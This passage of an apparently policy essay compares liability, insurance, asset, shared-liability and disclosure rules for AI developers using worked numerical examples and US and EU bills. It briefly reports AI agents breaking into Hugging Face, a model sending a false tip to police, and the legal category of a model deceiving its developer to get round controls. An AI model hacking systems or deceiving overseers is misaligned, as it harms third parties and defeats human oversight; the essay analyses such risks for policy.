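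The objection applies to single answers as well as whole models. Suppose an answer about the safe dose of a medicine is worth $1 to the person asking but earns the developer only 10 cents. One answer in a million contributes to $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is 50 cents per answer. People are better off if the model answers, but under strict liability the developer loses an average of 40 cents per answer and will make the model refuse. A court applying negligence correctly would clear the developer.

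Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. But Ramakrishnan notes that a general grant to AI companies wouldn't change the 40-cent loss on each answer. Only a subsidy for particular kinds of answer would change it, and a government would struggle to run one. He admits that a negligence rule can also discourage useful answers, because courts make mistakes and trials are expensive, but judges can dismiss weak negligence claims early.

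The same difficulty is greater for open-weight models, because their developers can't supervise what other people do with them and many of the benefits, such as independent safety research and competition with the largest companies, go to others. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban these models, as 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The companies argue that open models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic doubts.

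Strict liability could also encourage developers to publish their models' weights to make harms harder to trace. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has logs that may link the model to an attack, while an attacker who downloads the weights leaves no such logs. If publishing the weights cut the share of traced harms from 100% to 30%, a careless developer would save $14 million. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule offers some protection against this, because a jury could find that publishing a dangerous model was itself careless.

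He makes a similar argument about disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would destroy $1 trillion of property under the first release and $5 trillion under the second, which is more profitable. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it had taken care. This advantage is modest, because under either rule a developer facing a ruinous claim may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to pay it.

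### Multiplying damages for hidden harm

Neither rule removes the reward for secrecy. Under strict liability, a careless developer whose victims trace 30% of its harms expects to pay $6 million, which is $9 million less than a careful developer that keeps full records. Multiplying the careless developer's damages by 1/0.3, or about 3.3, raises its expected cost to $20 million, which is $5 million more than the careful developer's.

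Multiplying damages works only if courts apply the multiplier to the secretive developer alone. If they applied it to everyone, the careful developer's expected cost would rise to about $26.7 million, still $6.7 million more than its rival's. A negligence rule reduces that danger, because a careful developer pays multiplied damages only when a court wrongly finds it negligent. Its expected cost would still be lower than its rival's as long as courts made that mistake in fewer than 60% of its accidents.

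Courts also need to know how much harm goes untraced, which is inherently hard to measure. If victims actually traced 60% of the harms, the secretive developer would expect to pay $40 million for $20 million of expected harm under the same multiplier. And a developer with $100 million and 30% of its harms traced expects to pay $600,000 whatever the multiplier, because it can't pay more than it has.

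Ramakrishnan suggests a version that doesn't require an estimate of the tracing rate. Legislatures could increase damages when a developer loses a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not hired independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. Unlike a uniform multiplier, these rules would spare a developer the extra damages if it had looked for faults and reported them.

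Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer that skipped a safety precaution used by a comparable company, if the precaution might have prevented a catastrophe that followed. Careful developers would then set the standard for reckless ones. But companies could avoid the penalty if none of them adopted an expensive precaution. He doubts that any of these changes could fully offset the incentive that liability gives developers to avoid learning about risks, and he concludes that binding rules are also needed.

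### Charging for a disaster before it happens

Weil's best-known proposal tries to charge developers for disasters they could never pay for. A court can't collect after such a disaster, but it can collect after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. Weil would therefore have courts add punitive damages in these smaller cases, even if nobody had acted maliciously. In its simplest form, the formula is

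punitive damages per case = *P* × *U* / *N*

where *P* is the chance of the disaster, *U* the part of the harm that the developer couldn't pay for, and *N* the number of smaller claims expected to succeed.

The careless developer with $100 million in assets has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. It couldn't pay for $900 million of that, so *P* × *U* is $18 million. If ten smaller accidents are likely to lead to successful claims, each should carry $1.8 million in punitive damages. Adding the $2 million it already expected to lose in the disaster, the developer now expects to pay $20 million, the same as a solvent one. If the $10 million precaution would also cut the smaller accidents by three quarters, taking it would reduce the total to $15 million, including the precaution itself, so the developer takes it.

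Weil's proposal faces several obstacles in American law. Legislatures or courts would have to relax the usual requirement that punitive damages follow only from malice or conscious disregard of danger. If each small accident did $100,000 of harm, punitive damages of $1.8 million would be 18 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court has discouraged ratios of even ten to one. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people who aren't part of the case. Weil's supporters can point to *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

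A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't happened. An estimate of 0.2% instead of 2% would cut the damages by 90%, and in most cases nobody could tell which figure was right.

Even with accurate estimates, developers might suppress only the small accidents. Suppose a $1 million filter would stop all ten small accidents but leave the 2% chance of disaster unchanged. The developer would then expect to pay $3 million, far less than the $15 million it would pay if it took the real precaution, and there would be fewer warnings of the disaster. Weil's fuller formula is meant to prevent this by putting more of the damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need to understand the system well enough to identify those accidents.

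The proposal could also penalise developers for looking for failures in their own systems. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police by examining its own tests. If every such discovery could lead to a liability claim for a possible catastrophe, developers would have a strong financial reason not to look.

### Bills in the United States

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act on 30 September 2025 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement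 in Development (AI LEAD) Act*).

The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, which would make careless developers easier to sue. But it doesn't prescribe safety steps, so a careful developer still couldn't know in advance how much testing was enough. Product liability also generally covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. Ramakrishnan points out that this excludes models that a company uses internally, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

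The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful models. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The worked example's property damage of exactly $1 billion would fall just short. Deaths linked to one developer's models over twelve months count together, so the bill could apply to many separate suicides as well as a single attack.

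This bill covers development and training as well as release, so it would apply if a model escaped from an internal test and did enough damage. It spares most small companies, because it covers only developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. It also exempts universities and businesses that use somebody else's model. Developers that publish weights would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by altered versions of their models.

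The exemption for deployers could hurt careful developers. If a reckless business switched off human supervision of a well-tested model and caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe the full damages under this bill, though victims could still sue the business under other laws. The institute defends the exemption by arguing that deployers can do little to test the models they buy, and that developers use contracts to pass liability on to them. The bill makes such contracts unenforceable.

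Developers could still pass the cost on in their fees. This would be useful if they all paid for the harm they caused, because customers would then pay more for riskier models. But suppose the careful developer and its rival with $100 million each have a million customers. To cover its costs under strict liability, the careful developer would have to charge each customer $15 more, and the rival only $2 more. Customers who couldn't judge safety would see only that the reckless rival's product was cheaper.

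The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would give developers more credit for care. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would consider its testing, its safeguards and whether people could realistically stop it. Deployers and distributors could share liability with the developer, which would give victims more defendants to collect from. But a small business could owe the full damages if the other defendants couldn't pay.

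Developers would also have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If a developer failed to produce them, the court could assume that the missing records would have counted against it. In the worked example, the secretive developer pays for 30% of harms. To cancel its advantage, this rule would have to raise that share to 75% under strict liability, or to 50% under negligence. It might not, because the assumption helps a victim prove that the model was defective but not that this particular model caused the injury.

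The break-in at Hugging Face made liability a more urgent issue in Congress. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent. He recommended strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that several Republicans were more worried about falling behind China.

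Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have since introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Without the words "should have known", a developer could protect itself by not testing. Murphy also wants executives to face possible prison sentences. Prison could deter a founder whose company has no money to lose, though prosecutors would have to meet a higher standard of proof than a plaintiff.

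Other proposals are less developed. A Senate draft from September would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could prevent states from adopting the institute's bills. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats are preparing further bills on testing and liability for when they take control of Congress in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). None of these proposals is law, and bills that the current Congress hasn't passed before that January will lapse.

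### The European Union's new rule

The European Union has gone further with its revised product liability directive, which doesn't require victims to prove carelessness and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

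These rules should make secretive developers pay more often, but a company can hand over only the evidence it has. A developer that never kept logs may still benefit, so the record-keeping duty in the institute's product bill would be a useful addition.

A careful developer pays too if its product was defective. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The developer's own knowledge makes no difference, so it gains nothing by not looking for defects. Foreign developers don't automatically escape liability, since victims can sue the company that imported the product into the EU.

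The AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for carelessness, but the Commission withdrew it because it saw no prospect of agreement. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, once a company's fault was proven, presumed that it had caused the system's output. The directive would also have helped businesses, which now depend on national laws that may make it harder to sue careless developers.

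### When each rule narrows the gap

The table compares a careful developer with three reckless rivals. The careful developer is solvent, and victims can always trace the harm it causes. Each figure is the cost gap in millions of dollars, and a positive number favours the reckless developer.

| Rule | Solvent rival, all harm traced | Solvent rival, 30% traced | Rival with $100m, all harm traced |
|---|---|---|---|
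| Strict liability | −5 | +9 | +13 |
| Negligence, no mistakes by courts | −10 | +4 | +8 |
| Negligence, half of the rival's victims can't prove carelessness | 0 | +7 | +9 |
| Strict liability, damages multiplied for the secretive rival | −5 | −5 | +13 |
| Negligence without mistakes, same multiplier | −10 | −10 | +8 |
| Strict liability with Weil's punitive damages | −5 | +9 | −5 |

Replacing negligence with strict liability narrows the gap between careful and reckless developers if the reckless developer can pay and has often escaped liability because victims couldn't prove carelessness. It widens the gap if courts already judge care well or if the reckless developer has few assets. Under those conditions, moving from strict liability to negligence helps the careful developer, and a malfunction doctrine makes careless rivals less likely to escape liability.

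A damages multiplier narrows the gap when courts can tell who concealed harm and the concealer can pay. If courts apply it to every developer, it can widen the gap, because a careful developer with good records then pays multiplied damages more often than a rival whose harms stay hidden. The effect depends on how much harm the rival hides. Under strict liability, a uniform multiplier of 3.3 still narrows the gap slightly when 30% of the rival's harm is traced, but widens it when only 20% is traced.

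Weil's punitive damages help most against a rival that can pay for smaller accidents but not for a disaster. They widen the gap between the careful developer and its rival if neither can pay for a disaster and the rival hides its smaller accidents while the careful developer reports its own.

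## Requiring insurance, minimum assets or shared liability

A developer with $100 million can't pay for a $1 billion accident, but it may be able to buy insurance against one. Suppose the law required it to buy full cover before releasing its system. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be about $20 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The precaution costs $10 million, so taking it would bring the total to $15 million, which is now cheaper than skipping it.

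The law has to require this developer to buy insurance. Without insurance, skipping the precaution costs it only $2 million, and it has no reason to spend $20 million protecting strangers from losses it would never have to pay.

Compulsory insurance also reverses the cost gap. Under strict liability alone, the solvent careful developer expected to pay $13 million more than its thinly funded, reckless rival. If the rival must buy insurance and still skips the precaution, it pays $5 million more than the careful developer.

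This result depends on how much the insurance covers, how the insurer sets the premium and whether victims can prove their claims. The table gives the thinly funded developer's expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars. Where cover is capped, the developer could also lose its own $100 million.

| Insurance | Without precaution | With precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
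| None | 2 | 10.5 | Skip it |
| Full cover, priced by conduct | 20 | 15 | Take it |
| Full cover, same $20m premium for everyone | 20 | 30 | Skip it |
| $300m of cover, priced by conduct | 8 | 12 | Skip it |
| $50m of cover, priced by conduct | 3 | 10.75 | Skip it |
| Full cover, priced by conduct, 30% of harm traced | 6 | 11.5 | Skip it |

An insurer that can't tell whether a developer took care has to charge everyone the same, so the precaution saves the developer nothing. Insurance can even make the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard. The developer would pay up to $1.5 million for the same reduction in risk if it were uninsured, because its own $100 million would be at stake, but nothing if it were fully insured at a flat price. Making it pay the first $100 million of any claim would restore the old incentive, but not improve on it.

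The insurer's checks don't have to be perfect. If an audit always passes developers that took the precaution, and passing lowers the premium from $20 million to $5 million, taking the precaution is cheaper than not taking it as long as the audit catches more than two thirds of those that didn't.

With a cap, the insurance has to cover at least about $567 million before the precaution is worth buying. No amount of cover helps if victims can't trace the harm, because the insurer then expects few claims and charges little. More generally, the Institute for Law & AI argues in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance is unlikely to make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless the law first makes them liable for it.

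### Trout's case for insurers as regulators

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance usually creates moral hazard. He argues that insurance can still reduce harm on balance if something is already making companies take too little care and the insurer is willing and able to correct it. A shortage of assets is the best-known reason companies take too little care, but competition, overconfidence and the temptation to leave safety research to others are also reasons.

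Insurance has an advantage over higher damages when a developer is overconfident. The developer described earlier, which mistook a 2% risk for 0.1%, saw no point in the $10 million precaution. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge it $20 million without the precaution and $5 million with it, whatever the developer believed. Insurance helps less when developers are racing to release first. If the delay from taking the precaution would cost the developer $50 million in sales, a $15 million saving on its premium won't persuade it to wait.

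Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, very large accidents that injure third parties. Customers already push companies to prevent smaller accidents that affect the customers themselves, and people tend to neglect remote dangers until someone charges for them. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he cites nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. The insurers turned out to be much closer, but they were insuring a few similar plants that changed slowly, whereas AI models change every few months.

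Trout would require only a few major developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes. One specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Without competitors, the insurer wouldn't need to relax its checks to keep customers. It would also gain from safety research that helps every developer, since it pays all their claims. If the developers won't form a mutual, he suggests that the government make insurers offer cover through a joint company. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, which he and two co-authors published in September 2026, develops the idea and proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents.

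The mandate would bar pure captives, subsidiaries a company sets up to insure itself. A captive leaves the risk inside the same corporate group and gives no outsider a reason to inspect it.

However, Trout's mandate isn't aimed at the thinly funded developer in the example. The largest companies could already pay for most accidents, and a start-up that builds on someone else's model might fall outside a rule for a few major developers. The proposal is better suited to rich companies that misjudge their risks than to poor ones that can ignore them. A mandate for small developers would have to be broader, which Trout thinks would make it less effective.

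### What happened with cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), think AI insurers will mostly fail to make AI safer. Their evidence comes from cyber insurance. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry.

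One reason was that insurers lacked data, because companies didn't have to report most attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which can establish that a company uses encryption but not that it uses it properly. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, adds that closer inspection annoys clients, who can move to an insurer that asks fewer questions.

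Premiums of this kind would make things worse for careful developers. If a group of developers had $100 million each, and half were careful and half reckless, an insurer that couldn't tell them apart would charge each about $12.5 million. A careful developer would then pay $22.5 million including its precaution, and a reckless one $12.5 million. This $10 million gap is larger than the $8.5 million gap without insurance. If the careful developers responded by dropping the precaution, everyone's premium would rise to $20 million.

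Trout replies that even crude premiums discourage risky activity. The product described earlier, which would earn $12 million and carries a 2% risk that no precaution can reduce, would not be worth releasing if insurance cost $12.5 million. That is a benefit, but the same premium would also drive out a careful developer whose product earned less than $22.5 million. Trout also notes that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

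The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may be able to price risks such as driverless-car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. Both sides want the government to require more reporting of incidents, and both warn that an insurer can reduce its losses by helping clients avoid liability instead of accidents. The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics on ordinary commercial policies for AI agents. It is weaker evidence about a single compulsory insurer with its own inspectors, because nobody tried that for cyber security.

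### What insurers will cover now

For now, insurers are mostly reducing their cover for AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced an optional clause for general business policies that excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By mid-2026 a review of state filings had found 2,369 exclusions of generative AI in force across 49 states, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

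*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions, and AIG said it had no current plans to. Rosanes reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026) that most policies still don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and customers to argue about cover after something has gone wrong.

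These exclusions generally apply no matter how careful the customer was. A rich hospital that loses its cover has more of its own money at risk and may put off a useful system, while a company with no assets to lose can carry on.

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but according to CSIS they will pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Neither amount would make the precaution worthwhile for the thinly funded developer. Insurers could bear one large loss, but they fear that a fault in a widely used model could injure thousands of their customers at once.

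Requiring $1 billion of cover today could therefore effectively ban small developers, including careful ones, unless a mutual insurer or the government supplied it. But Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that car insurance is a better model, because American car insurers fund an institute that tests vehicles and have a financial interest in honest results.

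Legislators have so far taken other approaches. The laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China's government issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other technologies, but CSIS says they are meant to speed up adoption.

### Minimum assets

A government could instead require every developer to hold enough money to pay for the harm it might do. Each developer's own money would then be at stake, so nobody would have to judge how careful it was. In the example, the minimum would be the $667 million worked out earlier for strict liability, or $500 million for negligence.

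The developer would have to keep the money for as long as people used the system. Otherwise, a start-up that is losing money, as Character.AI was, could spend it before victims made a claim. The rule would also have to bind both the subsidiary that runs the system and its rich parent.

Minimum asset requirements work less well when a precaution makes an accident smaller instead of less likely. A developer with $667 million would lose all of it in either a $1 billion or a $2 billion accident, so it gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces the damage from $2 billion to $1 billion. An insurer providing full cover would halve the premium for a developer that adopted the safeguard. Trout notes that economic theory therefore tends to favour asset requirements when developers mainly control the chance of harm, and insurance when they mainly control its size.

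The main drawback is that the rule excludes small developers even if they are careful. A careful start-up with $100 million would have to raise another $567 million and leave it unspent. If investors wanted a return eight percentage points a year above what the money earned in safe assets, this would cost the start-up about $45 million a year. Full insurance priced by conduct would cost it $5 million a year, if the accident risks in the example are annual. The Texas bonding rule was a compromise between the asset requirement and full insurance, since oil producers paid only a premium.

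### Making rivals pay what is left

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that if a leading AI developer became insolvent, the others would pay whatever it couldn't. He models this shared residual liability on the American funds through which insurance companies cover the claims of a failed competitor, and argues that it would give developers a reason to watch one another.

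The worked example supports him. The thinly funded developer would leave $900 million of the harm unpaid. Its rivals can expect to pay $18 million on its behalf at a 2% risk, and $4.5 million at 0.5%. The precaution would save the rivals $13.5 million on average, but it costs the developer a net $8.5 million. The rivals could pay for the precaution and still save money, or they could agree on common safety rules and audits. But paying for the precaution would reward the developer for having been reckless, and others might copy it.

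The incentive weakens as the number of rivals grows. Nine equal rivals would each gain only $1.5 million, so none would spend $2 million on inspecting the reckless developer, and each would hope that another did. They would need to share an inspector. Friedman suggests exempting safety agreements from competition law to remove any doubt that they are legal. But established developers could use the exemption to write rules that a new competitor couldn't afford to follow, or agree to slow releases in order to raise prices. An independent body with published standards would be safer than private meetings between rivals.

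Friedman's plan also makes careful developers pay for reckless ones. If a reckless developer's only rival were the solvent careful developer, the careful developer's expected cost would rise from $15 million to $33 million while the reckless developer's stayed at $2 million, widening the gap from $13 million to $31 million. Even if the careful developer persuaded its rival to take the precaution, the careful developer would have to pay $19.5 million and the rival $10.5 million. The policy could therefore make deployment safer and still leave the careful developer at a disadvantage.

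Friedman would reduce this unfairness by making riskier developers pay a larger share of the bill. But the measures of risk he suggests, such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, reflect a developer's size more than its care, so a large careful developer could owe more than a small reckless one.

He deals better with moral hazard. The responsible developer would have as much to lose as it does now, because rivals would normally pay only after it had run out of money. He would consider exceptions for a company close to a safety breakthrough, but many companies would probably claim to be close to one.

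The stricter of the Future of Life Institute's model bills also makes developers share liability, but only if they helped build the model that caused the catastrophe. Other developers would owe nothing, so they would have less reason to watch the ones that built it.

### Nuclear power and a government indemnity

American nuclear plants have operated under a similar arrangement for decades. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power at a price operators could afford. Each operator must buy as much private insurance as the market offers. If an accident costs more than that, every operator has to contribute, up to a fixed amount per reactor. Operators owe nothing beyond the combined total.

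A cap like that protects an industry but can weaken its incentive to take care. If a law capped an AI developer's liability at $300 million, the $10 million precaution would save even a solvent developer only $4.5 million in expected damages, so the developer would skip it. Nuclear operators have less freedom to skip precautions because a federal regulator inspects their plants and can shut them down.

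The shared payments seem to have encouraged operators to watch one another. Operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 partly because another operator's negligence could cost them money, according to the newsletter aashishreddy. But the accident at Three Mile Island months earlier had given them other reasons to worry about each other's plants.

CSIS warns against copying the act for AI because the act covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI models into millions of different processes. CSIS still recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large for private insurers. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes putting such a backstop above compulsory private insurance for developers and an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses.

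Price-Anderson also included a government indemnity, which operators paid for with fees based only on a plant's maximum power output. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) objects that such fees gave operators no reason to be careful about anything except the size of the plant. The paper proposes a compulsory indemnity for AI developers with a fee that depends on risk. Anyone using more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would pay the fee for each training run, and the government would cover the disasters that private insurers won't.

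To estimate the risks, the government would survey experts, including the developers themselves. It would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, a method designed to make honesty the best strategy. If 30% of experts put a risk at 1%, for instance, but experts had predicted, on average, that only 15% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. Developers would have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout would have independent experts outnumber them and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

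The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects that several developers supported would get larger public grants. Under the formula he recommends, a project given $1 million by each of four developers would get another $12 million, while a project given $4 million by one developer would get nothing more.

Developers would pay the fee before anything goes wrong, so it could influence them even if a disaster left no one able to pay compensation. In that respect it goes further than private insurance, minimum assets or shared liability. But it would help careful developers only if the experts knew what precautions each developer had taken. In Trout's sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so a careful developer and a reckless one using the same amount would pay the same fee.

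## Requiring disclosure and protecting those who disclose

Insurers, courts and governments can treat a careful developer better than a reckless one only if they know what each did. Disclosure laws can force secretive developers to reveal their failures, and can also reduce the disadvantage that open developers face when they reveal theirs.

In the earlier example of two equally dangerous developers, the one that reported everything paid $800,000 a year more because its trivial incidents became public. Requiring the secretive developer to report its trivial incidents would close that gap by raising its costs. Protecting the open developer from the consequences of its reports would also close it, by lowering the open developer's costs. A duty to report only serious incidents would not change the gap, because victims notice those anyway.

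### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53's wording.

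Both laws apply to frontier developers, which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the stricter duties on large developers by training its models through a small subsidiary.

Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses.

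| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
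| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No |

The frameworks could help courts judge negligence, because a jury can compare a developer's precautions with those its rivals published. But neither law sets a minimum safety standard for the frameworks, so a developer that promises more runs a greater risk of being penalised for falling short.

### Which failures stay out of sight

The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York uses the same four:

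- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and the model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

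Most of the failures described earlier would not qualify. Claude's false murder tip and visa applications hurt nobody. The break-in at Hugging Face probably wouldn't count either, unless OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. Legislators narrowed an earlier version of the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The reporting duty therefore mainly covers failures that would be hard to hide, while reporting minor ones is voluntary.

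Both deadlines also start only when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models may never have to report anything. Anthropic told Philadelphia's police about the false tip nine days after finding it. If the tip had been serious enough to require a report, that delay would have met California's deadline but missed New York's.

Both states exempt the reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Officials can pass reports to other agencies, which might investigate, but a victim who doesn't know which model injured them won't find out from a summary. The laws may therefore do little to help the secretive developer's victims trace more than 30% of harms.

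The penalties are small too. Suppose a developer would face $5 million in claims if it reported an incident, and outsiders would discover a concealed incident 30% of the time. Concealing the incident would cost $1.8 million on average, because the developer would pay the claims and California's maximum penalty of $1 million only if caught. At those odds, reporting would be cheaper only if the claims came to less than about $430,000. The earlier version of the bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million, which would have raised that figure to about $4.3 million. The calculation leaves out the loss of trust that hurt Cruise.

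Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to. These laws might therefore do little to deter the developer with $100 million in assets, which also has little to fear from a court.

### Employees who know what the records leave out

An employee can report a danger that the company never wrote down. At Cruise, for example, more than 100 people knew about the dragging that the company's first reports left out.

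SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter.

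This protection also applies to smaller frontier developers, and is one of the few parts of the law with real force against them. But it doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It also doesn't cover employees who tell a journalist or an outside evaluator, or engineers with no responsibility for safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law may protect some of them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act omits the whistleblower protection and third-party audits that were in earlier drafts.

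### Whether Congress will replace the state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they and others proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

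Audits would be a gain, because an auditor might find failures that a developer had avoided looking for. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the bill would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, and it drops the June draft's whistleblower protection, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. An employee could report incidents under the bill, as any member of the public could, but would have no new protection against being fired for it.

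*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Unless Congress acts before January, the state laws will stay in place for now.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

Neither state law gives a developer immunity for reporting. American aviation has offered pilots a limited form of it for fifty years.

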